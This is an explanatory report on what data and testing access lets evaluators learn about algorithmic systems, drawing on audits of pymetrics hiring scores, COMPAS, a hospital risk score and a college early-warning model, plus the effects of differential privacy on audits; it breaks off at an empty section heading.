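# Data access in the testing and evaluation of AI systems: what it shows, what it costs and where it falls short

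## What evaluators can be given

An audit, or evaluation, of an AI system is a systematic check of the system, and often of how its developer built it, against criteria set in advance. The criteria may come from a law, an industry standard or the developer's own promises. An evaluator, or auditor, is independent if the developer neither owns nor controls it. Outsiders routinely check cars, food and company accounts in this way, but the most advanced AI systems get less scrutiny. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most outside assessments of these systems still rely on public information and on products open to anyone.

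To go further, an evaluator needs access from the company. Data access means receiving records to read or analyse, such as the examples a model learned from, logs of its decisions, or records of what later happened to the people it assessed. Testing access means being able to run the system on inputs the evaluator chooses and see what it does. An evaluator can have either without the other. NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), part of a report by a US government agency for telecommunications and information policy, lists "documentation, data, code, and models" as the least that independent evaluators will sometimes need. Commenters told the agency that the lack of such access was one of the chief barriers to accountability.

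### A tool that scores job applicants

The vendor pymetrics supplied 156 employers with tools that gave each job applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended everyone who scored above 0.5. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and appetite for risk, and a model scored their play. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people. They believe that employers very probably rejected anyone the model did not recommend, usually without a human looking at the application.

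An evaluator who receives the training data, the examples from which the model learned, can examine what the developer taught the tool to look for. For each client, pymetrics used the game play of at least 50 people already in the job as examples of a good fit, and random profiles from its database as examples of the opposite. An evaluator would want to check who those employees were, because if an employer picked mostly young men, the model could learn to prefer whatever distinguishes young men's play, even without being given an applicant's age or sex. An internal Amazon recruiting tool had a similar problem. It learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", according to a 2018 news report cited in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026).

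The training data do not determine how the finished tool behaves. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, distinguish two algorithms that people tend to conflate. A "trainer" takes the data and a goal, such as predicting sales revenue, and produces a "screener", which scores the applicants. Developers also make many other choices, and Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the same training data can therefore lead to models that differ widely in accuracy and fairness. As Kleinberg and colleagues put it, "To know what an algorithm will do, one must run it." An evaluator who holds only the data may find reason to suspect the tool, but cannot establish that it is at fault.

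With the tool's logged scores, the evaluator can see whom it recommended. Logs are a type of operational record, meaning any record a system leaves from its use. They are very useful because they cover real applicants in the numbers in which they applied, but they contain only what somebody recorded. About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data gave no race. Bommasani and colleagues chose not to guess it and think they undercounted the harm as a result.

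An evaluator also cannot tell from a log whether a score was right. That requires outcome data, here the later performance of the people hired. Such data is incomplete because an employer learns how its recruits turned out but never how the rejected applicants would have done. Economists call this the "selective labels" problem. It arises in *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), which uses a firm's archive that held demographic details for all applicants but interview results only for those the firm had interviewed. An evaluator can therefore use outcome data to check the tool's recommendations, but not most of its rejections.

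Testing access also lets evaluators check whether an applicant's score would have changed if one detail had been different. A human recruiter may not know the answer, but an evaluator who can run the tool can change the detail and compare the scores. The method predates AI hiring. In a study published in 2004, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers matched fictitious applications, some under distinctively white names and some under distinctively Black ones, and compared callback rates. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applies the same design to language models. For each of 6,006 real job postings, the researchers created four pairs of invented applicants, one Black and one white in each pair, and had the models evaluate all 24,024 pairs.

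In a log, Black and white applicants also differ in schooling, experience and the jobs they applied for, so the evaluator has to argue about which difference produced a gap in scores. Matched applications remove most of that ambiguity, but the applicants are invented. A gap between them may not equal the gap among real applicants, and the evaluator finds only the problems that the chosen inputs reveal. The method is also hard to apply to some tools. The pymetrics models, for example, scored game play, so there was no name on a résumé to swap.

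Bommasani and colleagues combined records with a test. The logs showed that 4% of the people who had applied to ten positions received no recommendation for any of them. To find out whether such people would be rejected everywhere or had applied to the wrong positions, the researchers drew 1,000 real applicants at random and asked pymetrics to score them with 495 of its models. Results came back for 939, and each of them received a recommendation from at least 52 models. The logs alone could not have shown this, because they only cover applications that people made. The test was indirect, however, because the company ran the models.

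### Counting a group disparity

A group disparity is a difference between groups of people in how a system treats them or how often it errs. A system can show one of these differences without the other, as in the following example with invented numbers. As an experiment, an employer hires every applicant regardless of score and records a year later who did the job well.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
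| Recommended, did the job well | 42 | 30 |
| Recommended, did the job badly | 8 | 16 |
| Not recommended, did the job well | 18 | 30 |
| Not recommended, did the job badly | 32 | 24 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool recommends. For group A it is (42 + 8) / 100, or 50%. For group B it is (30 + 16) / 100, or 46%. Evaluators can calculate these rates from the logged scores and a record of each applicant's group alone.

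A false positive here is a recommended applicant who did the job badly. The false positive rate is the number of these applicants divided by the number of all applicants who did the job badly, recommended or not. That gives 8 / (8 + 32), or 20%, for group A and 16 / (16 + 24), or 40%, for group B. The tool also fails to recommend 18 of the 60 good workers in group A and 30 of the 60 in group B. So it selects the two groups at nearly the same rate but is much worse at telling good workers from bad ones in group B. An evaluator with only the logs would have seen a four-point gap in selection rates and might have looked no further.

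Without the experiment, nobody would know how well the people who were not recommended would have done the job. The two "not recommended" rows would merge into one, and the evaluator could not calculate the false positive rate. The evaluator could still calculate the share of *recommended* applicants who did badly (16% in group A, about 35% in group B), but this is a different quantity that is easy to confuse with the false positive rate. "Did the job well" is also usually a manager's opinion, with whatever bias the manager has. Finally, a false positive benefits a job applicant but harms a person wrongly flagged by a tool that predicts something bad, such as default on a loan.

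American regulators have long judged hiring by selection rates. Under the "four-fifths rule", a procedure shows adverse impact if a group's selection rate is less than 0.8 times the highest group's rate and the gap is too large to be explained by chance. Group B's ratio of 0.92 is well above that threshold. The rule may not last, because the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission is close to withdrawing the decades-old guidelines on unintended discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

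The level of detail in the records matters as much as having them. Across all pymetrics applications, the tool recommended 58.3% of white and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.9. An evaluator who received only these totals would have cleared the tool, and totals published earlier by the company's own researchers had also shown no cause for concern. Bommasani and colleagues had a record of each application that included the position, so they could calculate the ratio separately for every position with at least 30 applicants of known race. Of the 772 positions they could check for Black applicants, 82 showed adverse impact, and about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants had gone to those positions.

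### Black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access

Evaluators can be given different levels of access to a system. With black-box access, they can only submit inputs and see outputs. For example, they might submit an application and get back 0.47. White-box access also covers the system's inner workings, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves) and its activations (the values it computes on the way to an answer). It also lets evaluators train the model further to see what abilities emerge. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every part.

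Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access and gives evaluators a partial view of a model's internals. A common example is access to the probability that a language model assigns to each possible next word. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that evaluators can use these probabilities to estimate directly how a model tends to perform, whereas black-box testers have to sample answers repeatedly.

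None of these grades covers how the system was developed. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, introduced the term "outside-the-box" access for source code, documentation, training data, details of how the developer built and deployed the system, and the results of the developer's own tests. In the hiring example, it might include a memo on how the employer chose its 50 model employees, or a bias test that the vendor ran but did not publish. Outside-the-box access overlaps heavily with data access but is wider, since it includes material such as memos and code, which are not records of cases. According to Casper and colleagues, an evaluator cannot assess the training data from the weights alone, or put test questions to the model with only outside-the-box material.

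Other writers define white-box and grey-box access differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after something has gone wrong, counts training data as white-box and a deployed system's logs as grey-box. It sorts access by who typically has it: the model's owner, a business that uses someone else's model, or an outside investigator. A "grey-box audit" can therefore mean an examination of a model's probabilities or of a company's chat logs, so the label is of little use unless the evaluator also lists what they had access to.

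### Who evaluates, and why companies hold back

Internal evaluators work for the company whose system they check. Contracted evaluators are outsiders the company hires. Third-party evaluators, such as regulators, journalists and academics, are neither employees nor contractors of the company. Writers also call the three groups first-, second- and third-party auditors.

Evaluators of hiring tools have had different kinds of access. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), a survey of the field, recounts that Amazon dropped a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. The public rarely hears of such reviews. The survey also describes two contracted audits. At pymetrics, outside researchers examined the code and tested the tool on deliberately biased data. Critics objected that the company had paid for the study, that its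 employees were among the authors, and that it had marketed the result as a "third-party audit". The audit of HireVue relied on documents and interviews, and the company put the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement.

Evaluators with more access to a system tend to be less free to speak about it. Costanza-Chock told Marketplace, an American radio programme, that contracted auditors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements, while third-party auditors publish what they find and "have the least access to the system". *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) describes a similar spectrum, from insiders with privileged access to outsiders who are free to decide what to investigate and how to describe it.

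The trade-off is not inevitable. Bommasani and colleagues got their millions of records under an agreement with pymetrics. The company had 30 days to read a paper before publication and remove confidential information, but it could not veto the findings. The university had to encrypt the data, log everyone who had access and delete everything when the agreement ended. The team does not fit neatly into the usual categories, because its research was independent but it was bound by a contract.

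Few companies offer such terms, and some of their reasons are good. The first is to protect trade secrets. The more an evaluator receives, the easier it becomes to rebuild the product, and Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property of all. Another is users' privacy, because training data and logs are often about people who never agreed to let an auditor read them. Companies can reduce that risk with techniques such as differential privacy, which adds a controlled amount of random noise to statistics so that a reader learns little about any one person. Access also creates security risks, because weights can leak and a detailed account of a system's safeguards is useful to anyone who wants to break them.

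Companies also have less flattering reasons to limit access. Casper and colleagues note that a closer look could expose weak performance or careless risk management, damaging the company's reputation and possibly making it legally liable. Bommasani and colleagues fear that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data voluntarily.

Companies ration access, so it matters what an evaluator asks for. Researchers disagree about whether records or the chance to run the system does more to hold a developer to account. Cen and Alur treat black-box testing as the minimum for any meaningful audit, while Casper and colleagues hold that a rigorous audit also needs white-box and outside-the-box access.

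## Bias found in the records of two US risk scores

Two audits that shaped this field relied on records of real people. In 2016, journalists examined a score that American courts and jails use to judge how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2019, researchers examined a score that hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. Both teams compared the scores with what later happened to the people who received them, without running the software on inputs of their own, and both found large racial disparities.

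### ProPublica's audit of COMPAS

COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe (now trading as equivant), rates defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In Broward County, Florida, most people entering jail filled in a COMPAS questionnaire, and the county used the score mainly to decide whom to release before trial. *Machine Bias*, an article by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, described scores derived from 137 questions. Race was not among them, though one question was whether a parent had ever gone to jail. Northpointe gave the reporters the basics of its formula but kept the specific calculations secret.

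The reporters instead got their data from a customer, the Broward County sheriff's office. They chose Broward partly because Florida has strong open-records laws, and the office had to answer a public records request. It handed over the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters kept the scores of the 11,757 people assessed before trial, downloaded around 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched the two sets by name and date of birth. They checked 400 random cases and found errors in 3.75% of them.

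They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and some minor local offences. Northpointe's guide gave two years as the period the score was meant to predict, so they used the same period. They had enough follow-up to make the comparison for 7,214 people. They treated any score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels "medium" or "high", as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

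| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 5 or more, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Score of 5 or more, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Score of 4 or less, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Score of 4 or less, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| All | 3,696 | 2,454 |

Among Black defendants with no new arrest, 805 of 1,795 had a score of 5 or more, a false positive rate of 45%. The rate among white defendants was 23% (349 of 1,488). The opposite error was more common among white defendants. Of those who had a new arrest, 48% had received a low score, compared with 28% of Black defendants. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 or more, the gap in false positives remained, with Black defendants about three times as likely as white defendants to be false positives.

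### Why both sides' numbers were right

Northpointe replied that its scores meant the same thing for both groups. Among defendants who scored 5 or more, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest, so a judge could draw much the same conclusion from such a score whatever the defendant's race. Statisticians call this property predictive parity. A related property, calibration, holds if people with the same score, at every score from 1 to 10, reoffend equally often in each group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found in ProPublica's data that COMPAS came close to satisfying both.

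She also proved that the two sides' findings had to go together. Her argument uses four quantities for each group:

- *p*, the base rate: the share of the group who have a new arrest
- PPV, the positive predictive value: the share of people with high scores who have a new arrest
- FNR, the false negative rate: the share of people with a new arrest who had low scores
- FPR, the false positive rate

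The score correctly flags a fraction (1 − FNR) of the people who go on to have a new arrest. For every person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives for each person with a new arrest. To turn that into a share of the people *without* one, multiply by the ratio of the first group to the second, which is *p*/(1 − *p*):

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

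In the Broward data, the base rate *p* was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so *p*/(1 − *p*) was about 1.06 and 0.65 respectively. A score with a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 35% in both groups would have a false positive rate of 46% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants. A developer could close that gap only by letting the PPV or the FNR differ between the groups. An imperfect score cannot equalise all three measures while the base rates differ.

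The dispute was therefore about which comparison matters, which depends on how a high score affects a person. Chouldechova considered a simple sentencing policy in which high-risk defendants get the longest sentence allowed and everyone else gets the shortest. If those sentences were two years and one year, the Broward false positive rates would mean that Black defendants with no later arrest served about eleven weeks longer, on average, than white defendants with no later arrest, even if the score had equal predictive value for both groups. In its answer to Northpointe, ProPublica quoted the view that the score might be unbiased from a sentencer's perspective and still biased from a defendant's. But some risk scores are meant to direct people to help, and in those cases a false positive could benefit the person.

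*The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) uses the same records to compare the share of defendants rated higher risk with the share who had a new arrest. COMPAS rated 58.8% of Black defendants as higher risk, but only 51.4% had a new arrest. It rated 34.8% of white defendants as higher risk, and 39.3% had a new arrest. The tool thus predicted too much reoffending among Black defendants and too little among white defendants, which is another consequence of similar predictive values and different base rates.

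ProPublica published its data and calculations, which allowed others to find a mistake. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the reporters had kept too many people with a new arrest in their two-year sample. Correcting this lowers the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes the predictive values on which Northpointe based its defence. The false positive rates hardly change, because they are calculated only from people without a new arrest, and the extra people in the sample all had one.

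### The hospital score that predicted cost

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which offer patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used tools and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

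Like ProPublica, the team got its data from a customer, in this case a large academic hospital. The researchers had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished their analysis. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They had far more information than ProPublica. For each patient, they had the risk score, the insurance claims that went into it and a detailed record of what followed, including diagnoses, laboratory results and costs. They also knew what the developers had trained the software to predict.

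At this hospital, patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified for the programme automatically. For those above the 55th, the hospital asked the patient's doctor to consider it. Obermeyer and colleagues found that at the 97th percentile Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than white patients with equal scores. To estimate how many places Black patients had lost as a result, the researchers simulated replacing the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

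The software did not use race. The bias came from what its developers had trained it to predict, a patient's total medical spending over the coming year. It predicted spending about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including practical barriers to reaching a doctor, distrust and discrimination, but their records do not show how much each contributed.

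Because they had the inputs, they could test this explanation. They trained three new models in the same way and on the same patients, changing only the target:

| Target | Black share of the highest-risk 3% |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-ranked patients. The illness model was modestly worse at identifying patients with high spending, as its highest-ranked patients accounted for 12.1% of all spending, against 16.5% for the cost model.

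The team then took the results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patient records. At equal scores, Black patients in those records had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the researchers and the company tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They tested this change only as an experiment, but planned to carry the work into a future version of the product.

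Doctors corrected the score's bias only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from each band of scores would have given 26.9%.

### What invented patients would have missed

If the manufacturer had let an evaluator run the software but provided no patient records, the obvious test would have been to submit two invented patients who differed only in race. The software ignores race, so it would have given both the same score and passed the test.

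An evaluator could also keep an invented patient's diagnoses fixed and lower the past spending. If the score fell, the evaluator would learn that it depends on past spending as well as illness. That would be a useful warning, but it would not establish a racial disparity, which depends on whether American health care actually spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Invented patients cannot show this, because the evaluator decides how much was spent on them.

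Access to the real scores would not have been enough either, and might have misled an evaluator. The average Black patient in the hospital's data was at the 52nd percentile of risk and the average white patient at the 50th. Black patients were 17.7% of those who qualified automatically but only about 12% of the sample. An evaluator with only scores and race could easily have concluded that the tool slightly favoured Black patients. Adding health data changes that conclusion, because Black patients had an average of 1.9 active chronic illnesses, compared with 1.2 for white patients.

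The evaluator also needs data on the right outcome. The tool predicted later costs well for both groups, so it would have looked accurate and even-handed to an evaluator who had only cost data. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because the hospital also held medical records, which let them check the score against what it was meant to represent, illness.

Testing COMPAS on invented defendants could not have revealed its false positives. An evaluator can't call a score of 8 a mistake without knowing what the person did over the next two years, and an invented defendant has no such record. Testing could have shown which answers raise the score and by how much, which would have been useful to ProPublica.

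### Outcomes that are biased or missing

ProPublica had the scores but not the questionnaire answers behind them, which weakens one of its findings. The reporters found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to receive a medium or high score, after controlling for age, sex, criminal history, type of charge and later reoffending. Northpointe had told them that its formula also used factors such as education and employment. Without the answers, the reporters could not control for these factors, which may explain some of the difference.

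Outsiders could not be sure how many inputs the risk score used. In its 2018 *Official Response to Science Advances*, which concerned a different study, equivant objected that most of the 137 items measure a defendant's needs and are not used in the risk score. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) attributes such disputes largely to auditors' poor access. equivant's objection does not apply to the false positive rates, because calculating them takes only the score, the outcome and the person's race.

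The Broward records are an imperfect measure of offending because they rely on arrests, and police miss many crimes and watch some groups more closely than others. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 people, 50 reoffend, and that police arrest 40 of the 50 in one group but only 30 in the other. A perfect score would flag exactly the 50 reoffenders in each group. Checked against arrest records, it would seem to have 10 false positives among 60 people in the heavily policed group (17%) and 20 among 70 in the other (29%), so it would look biased against the group that police watched less. By the same logic, a tool that had learned to predict arrests could look fair while overstating how often the heavily policed group offends. The Broward records cannot show how far uneven policing distorted ProPublica's comparison, or in which direction.

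Medical records are better evidence of illness than arrests are of crime, but they have a similar weakness, because a clinician has to see a patient before diagnosing an illness. Black patients in the hospital study were sicker than white patients but made fewer outpatient visits per year (4.31 against 4.94). If some of their illnesses went undiagnosed, the true gap in health was larger than the researchers measured.

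Some outcomes never happen, so no records of them exist. ProPublica collected jail and prison records to allow for time in custody, but nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released, just as nobody knows how a rejected job applicant would have performed. Decisions based on a score can also change the outcomes that evaluators later use to judge it. If the hospital's programme had made its patients much healthier, a correct high score would have looked too high. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks to rule out a large effect of this kind.

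Developers can also create a gap by leaving people out of the data. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes an audit by the organisation Eticas of a score that estimates children's risk of harm. The developers had excluded 16- and 17-year-olds, and children without information about their parents, from both training and testing, but the system still scored these children every month. No one could tell from the test results how well it scored them, although an evaluator with the data could at least see who was missing. The findings came out six years after the audit because no one was obliged to publish them.

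### A college's early warning system

A recent audit of this type faced several of these difficulties at once. Centennial College in Ontario uses an early warning system to identify new students who may not finish their programmes, so that advisers can offer them help. For *Fairness Audits of Institutional Risk Models in Deployed ML Pipelines*, McConvey, Das and colleagues (2026) obtained the college's training data and design documents, used them to build a replica of the model, and audited the replica instead of the live model.

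The data covered 102,353 student records from 2011 to 2019. Following the college's design, the researchers trained one model for domestic students and another for international students, using 45 facts known at admission, including age and gender. Race and disability were not available, so the audit could not examine them. The researchers trained the models on the earlier records, then compared predictions with what happened for the 15,461 students in the most recent records.

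In this system a "positive" is a prediction that the student will succeed, so a false positive is a struggling student whom the college overlooks.

| | False positive rate, domestic | False positive rate, international |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 32% | 26% |
| Men | 23% | 18% |
| Aged 19–20 | 20% | 18% |
| Aged 36–40 | 61% | 70% |

The replica failed to flag most of the students in their late thirties who did not finish. It wrongly flagged 21% of the domestic 19- and 20-year-olds who succeeded, compared with 8% of those aged 36 to 40.

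Chouldechova's arithmetic applies here too. In the training data, 73% of domestic women completed their programmes, compared with 59% of domestic men, and older students did better than the youngest. A model that is equally reliable for each group will tend to miss a larger share of the struggling students in the groups that do better. These gaps affect the students concerned, but they do not by themselves prove that the developers made a mistake.

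McConvey and colleagues put more of the blame on how the college uses the predictions. It ranks students and labels the bottom 23% high risk, the next 27% medium risk and the rest low risk. Students with anything from about a 41% to an 80% chance of success are labelled medium risk and treated the same. Among students who did not finish, 74% of the men and 63% of the women had been labelled high risk. The researchers estimate that this sends intensive help to roughly 300 additional men a year. An evaluator who looked only at the model's probabilities would have missed this step, which happens after the model has run.

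The audit's conclusions about the live system depend on how closely the replica matches it. The researchers consider the match close but imperfect, and the same training data can produce models that behave differently. The outcome is also an imperfect measure of who needs help, much as cost was of illness. The college counts students who transfer elsewhere or change programme as unsuccessful, along with those who drop out, although many of them may need no help. The researchers also had no record of which students received support, so if an adviser helped a flagged student graduate, the data would count a correct warning as an error.

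Several members of the team then asked what a college could do about such disparities if a vendor controlled the model. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used 168,550 student records from an Ontario college to test six methods of adjusting predictions without altering the model. The methods moved errors from one group to another but did not consistently reduce them. Two of the methods favoured groups that were already better off, because the researchers' versions used group size to decide which groups were disadvantaged. Some adjustments improved the fairness figures on an administrator's dashboard but left the burden of errors on students the same or worse. The team could see this only because it had the students' outcomes.

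## What privacy protection does to an audit

The audits of COMPAS, the hospital score and the college's warning system all relied on records of what happened to individual people, such as arrests, illnesses and unfinished degrees. Anyone else who obtained those records could learn the same things, so organisations often alter such data before sharing it. They may remove names and columns, share only a sample, add noise to totals or generate artificial records. All of these changes can affect what an evaluator finds.

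### Why removing names is not enough

Re-identification means working out whom a record describes after someone has removed the name, usually by matching details in the record to a source that includes names. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) cites an estimate from 2000 that ZIP code, sex and date of birth together single out about 87% of Americans. Other researchers showed that they could identify people in a release of Netflix film ratings by comparing it with ratings on IMDb. The details that help an attacker link records can also help an evaluator, as they did when ProPublica's reporters linked COMPAS scores to criminal records.

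Free text is particularly hard to anonymise. Wen and Li generated 822 interview transcripts based on real people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit, removed the direct identifiers, and asked language models to name each person. The five best set-ups, all with web search, got 47% to 48% right. Three models named 15% to 28% of the people without searching. Wen and Li then masked names of places, organisations and the like in a sample of the transcripts that models had identified, and at least one model still identified 85% of them.

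These figures probably overstate the risk for most people, because everyone in the test had a public web page. When the researchers tried their method on 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without names, they verified matches for 43, or 3.4%. They had no list of the true identities, so they could not tell how many they had missed. Chat logs also contain free text, so removing names from them is weak protection.

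Audits for discrimination are also difficult because they need data, such as race, that organisations often avoid collecting. LinkedIn knows the race or ethnicity of only about 6% of its US members, according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026). People in small groups are also easier to single out. *A Roadmap for Greater Public Use of Privacy-Sensitive Government Data* (2022), a workshop report, notes that the risk of re-identification falls disproportionately on people with rare health conditions and on racial and ethnic minorities. Evaluators often most want to know how a system treats these same people.

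### A simulation with parole and insurance records

Zaccour and colleagues measured how much privacy protection and poor data can mislead an auditor. They simulated audits on complete records, degraded the records in various ways, and checked whether an auditor would still reach the same conclusion.

The researchers used two public datasets. One covers 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia between 2013 and 2015, and includes whether each reoffended within three years. The other has 221,702 survey records of people on low incomes in New York State from 2015 to 2018, and includes whether each had public health insurance. Acting as the organisation, the researchers trained a model on 70% of each dataset and kept the other 30% for the auditor, which was about 7,750 records for Georgia and 66,525 for New York. The Georgia model's predictions were correct 68% of the time and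 the New York model's 77%.

In Georgia, the simulated auditor compared the rates at which the model predicted that Black and white parolees would reoffend. In New York, the researchers imagined an agency using the model to find and help people without insurance, so a person wrongly predicted to be insured would miss out. The auditor there averaged the racial gaps in the false positive rate and the true positive rate (the share of insured people correctly predicted to be insured).

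Both models had fairly small racial disparities. To create large ones, the researchers changed the race in the records, assigning 95% of the people with a positive prediction to the disadvantaged group and everyone else to the other group. A competent audit should easily find this artificial disparity.

The auditor had one of three levels of access:

| Access | What the auditor has | A real audit with similar access |
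|---|---|---|
| Totals only | Counts of correct and incorrect predictions for each group | The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights on a Dutch system for detecting childcare benefit fraud |
| Records with predictions | A record for each person, including race and outcome, plus the model's predictions or the chance to query it | ProPublica on COMPAS |
| Records without predictions | The same records, plus the model's type and settings, from which the auditor builds a copy | The replica of Centennial College's early warning system |

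Totals can be enough to support a legal case. The Dutch institute had no individual records and could not run the model, but its comparison served as evidence of indirect discrimination in proceedings against the government.

The researchers degraded the data in five ways:

- They gave the auditor a smaller sample, down to 1% of the records.
- They removed some of the model's inputs, starting with the least important.
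- They deleted between 1% and 60% of the values of the five most important inputs, but only for the disadvantaged group.
- They added differential privacy noise to the totals.
- They replaced the real records with synthetic data, meaning artificial records generated to resemble them.

They then counted three kinds of mistake an auditor could make: reporting a disparity that did not exist, missing one that did, and finding bias against the wrong group, which they call a "reverse error". They also calculated how many of the degraded estimates fell within the 95% confidence interval from the complete records. This is a stricter test, because an estimate can fall outside the interval and still lead to the right conclusion. They repeated the experiments on 100 random splits of each dataset to reduce the effect of chance.

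### How much noise an audit can take

Differential privacy has an exact mathematical definition. Suppose that *D* and *D′* are two versions of a dataset that differ only in whether one person's record is included. A way of publishing results is ε-differentially private if, for any set of possible results,

P(result from *D*) ≤ e^ε × P(result from *D′*)

and the same holds with *D* and *D′* swapped. Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, give a more general version that also allows a small probability of exceeding this limit. The number ε is called the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.5, including the person can make a result at most 1.65 times as likely. At ε = 0.05, the limit is 1.05, so the result reveals almost nothing about whether that person was in the data.

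An organisation can publish a count after adding a random number from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Adding or removing one person changes a count by at most 1, so the count has a "sensitivity" of 1. Noise with a scale of 1/ε then ensures that adding or removing one person changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. The standard deviation of this noise is √2/ε.

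Suppose a tool flags 150 people in a group of 500, or 30%, and the size of the group is public. At ε = 0.5, the noise added to the count has a standard deviation of about 2.8 people, or 0.6 percentage points. The organisation might publish 147 or 154, and the auditor would calculate a rate of 29.4% or 30.8%. At ε = 0.05, the standard deviation is about 28 people, or 5.7 points. The organisation could then easily publish 120 or 180, and the auditor might conclude that the tool flags 24% or 36% of the group.

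An auditor looking for a disparity compares two such counts, and both contain noise. Even without noise, the counts would differ by chance, because the people in the data are only a sample of those the tool might judge. The table gives the standard deviation of the gap between the groups, in percentage points, from each source of error when the tool flags 30% of each group.

| People in each group | Chance variation in the sample | Noise at ε = 0.5 | Noise at ε = 0.05 |
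|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 8.0 |
| 2,500 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

With 500 people in each group, privacy noise at ε = 0.5 hardly matters, but at ε = 0.05 it could easily hide a seven-point gap. With 2,500 in each group, even noise at ε = 0.05 adds only about as much error as chance does. This is because making the groups five times larger cuts the effect of the noise to a fifth, but chance variation only to a little under half.

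Zaccour and colleagues found thresholds consistent with this arithmetic. The auditor needed an ε of about 0.5 for reliable results with 1,000 records in total, but an ε of 0.05 could be enough with more than 5,000. On the full samples, every estimate at ε = 0.5 fell within the baseline interval. With 1,000 Georgia records and a large disparity, only 41% did, but the researchers still thought it very unlikely that an auditor would draw the wrong conclusion.

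Newer work also suggests that moderate noise has little effect on results. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) examines how often a statistical test detects a real effect in samples of 15, 100 and 500 people when noise is added to the average to protect privacy. It uses a different privacy parameter, μ, where smaller again means more private. Noise had almost no effect on detection at μ = 1 or above for any of these sample sizes, and with 500 people it reduced detection substantially only at μ = 0.01. That test concerned a single average, though, and an audit has to compare groups. *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection Methods* (Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, 2023) found generally small errors in census figures except in thinly populated places.

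Each question about the same people uses part of the privacy budget. If an auditor wants ten breakdowns of the same people and the total budget is 0.5, an equal split leaves 0.05 for each, and the noise in each count grows from about 2.8 people to 28. Counts of groups that do not overlap do not have to split the budget, because each person affects only one count. An organisation can therefore publish the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions for every racial group using no more of the budget than a single count would. A further table by age would need its own share.

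### Small samples and small groups

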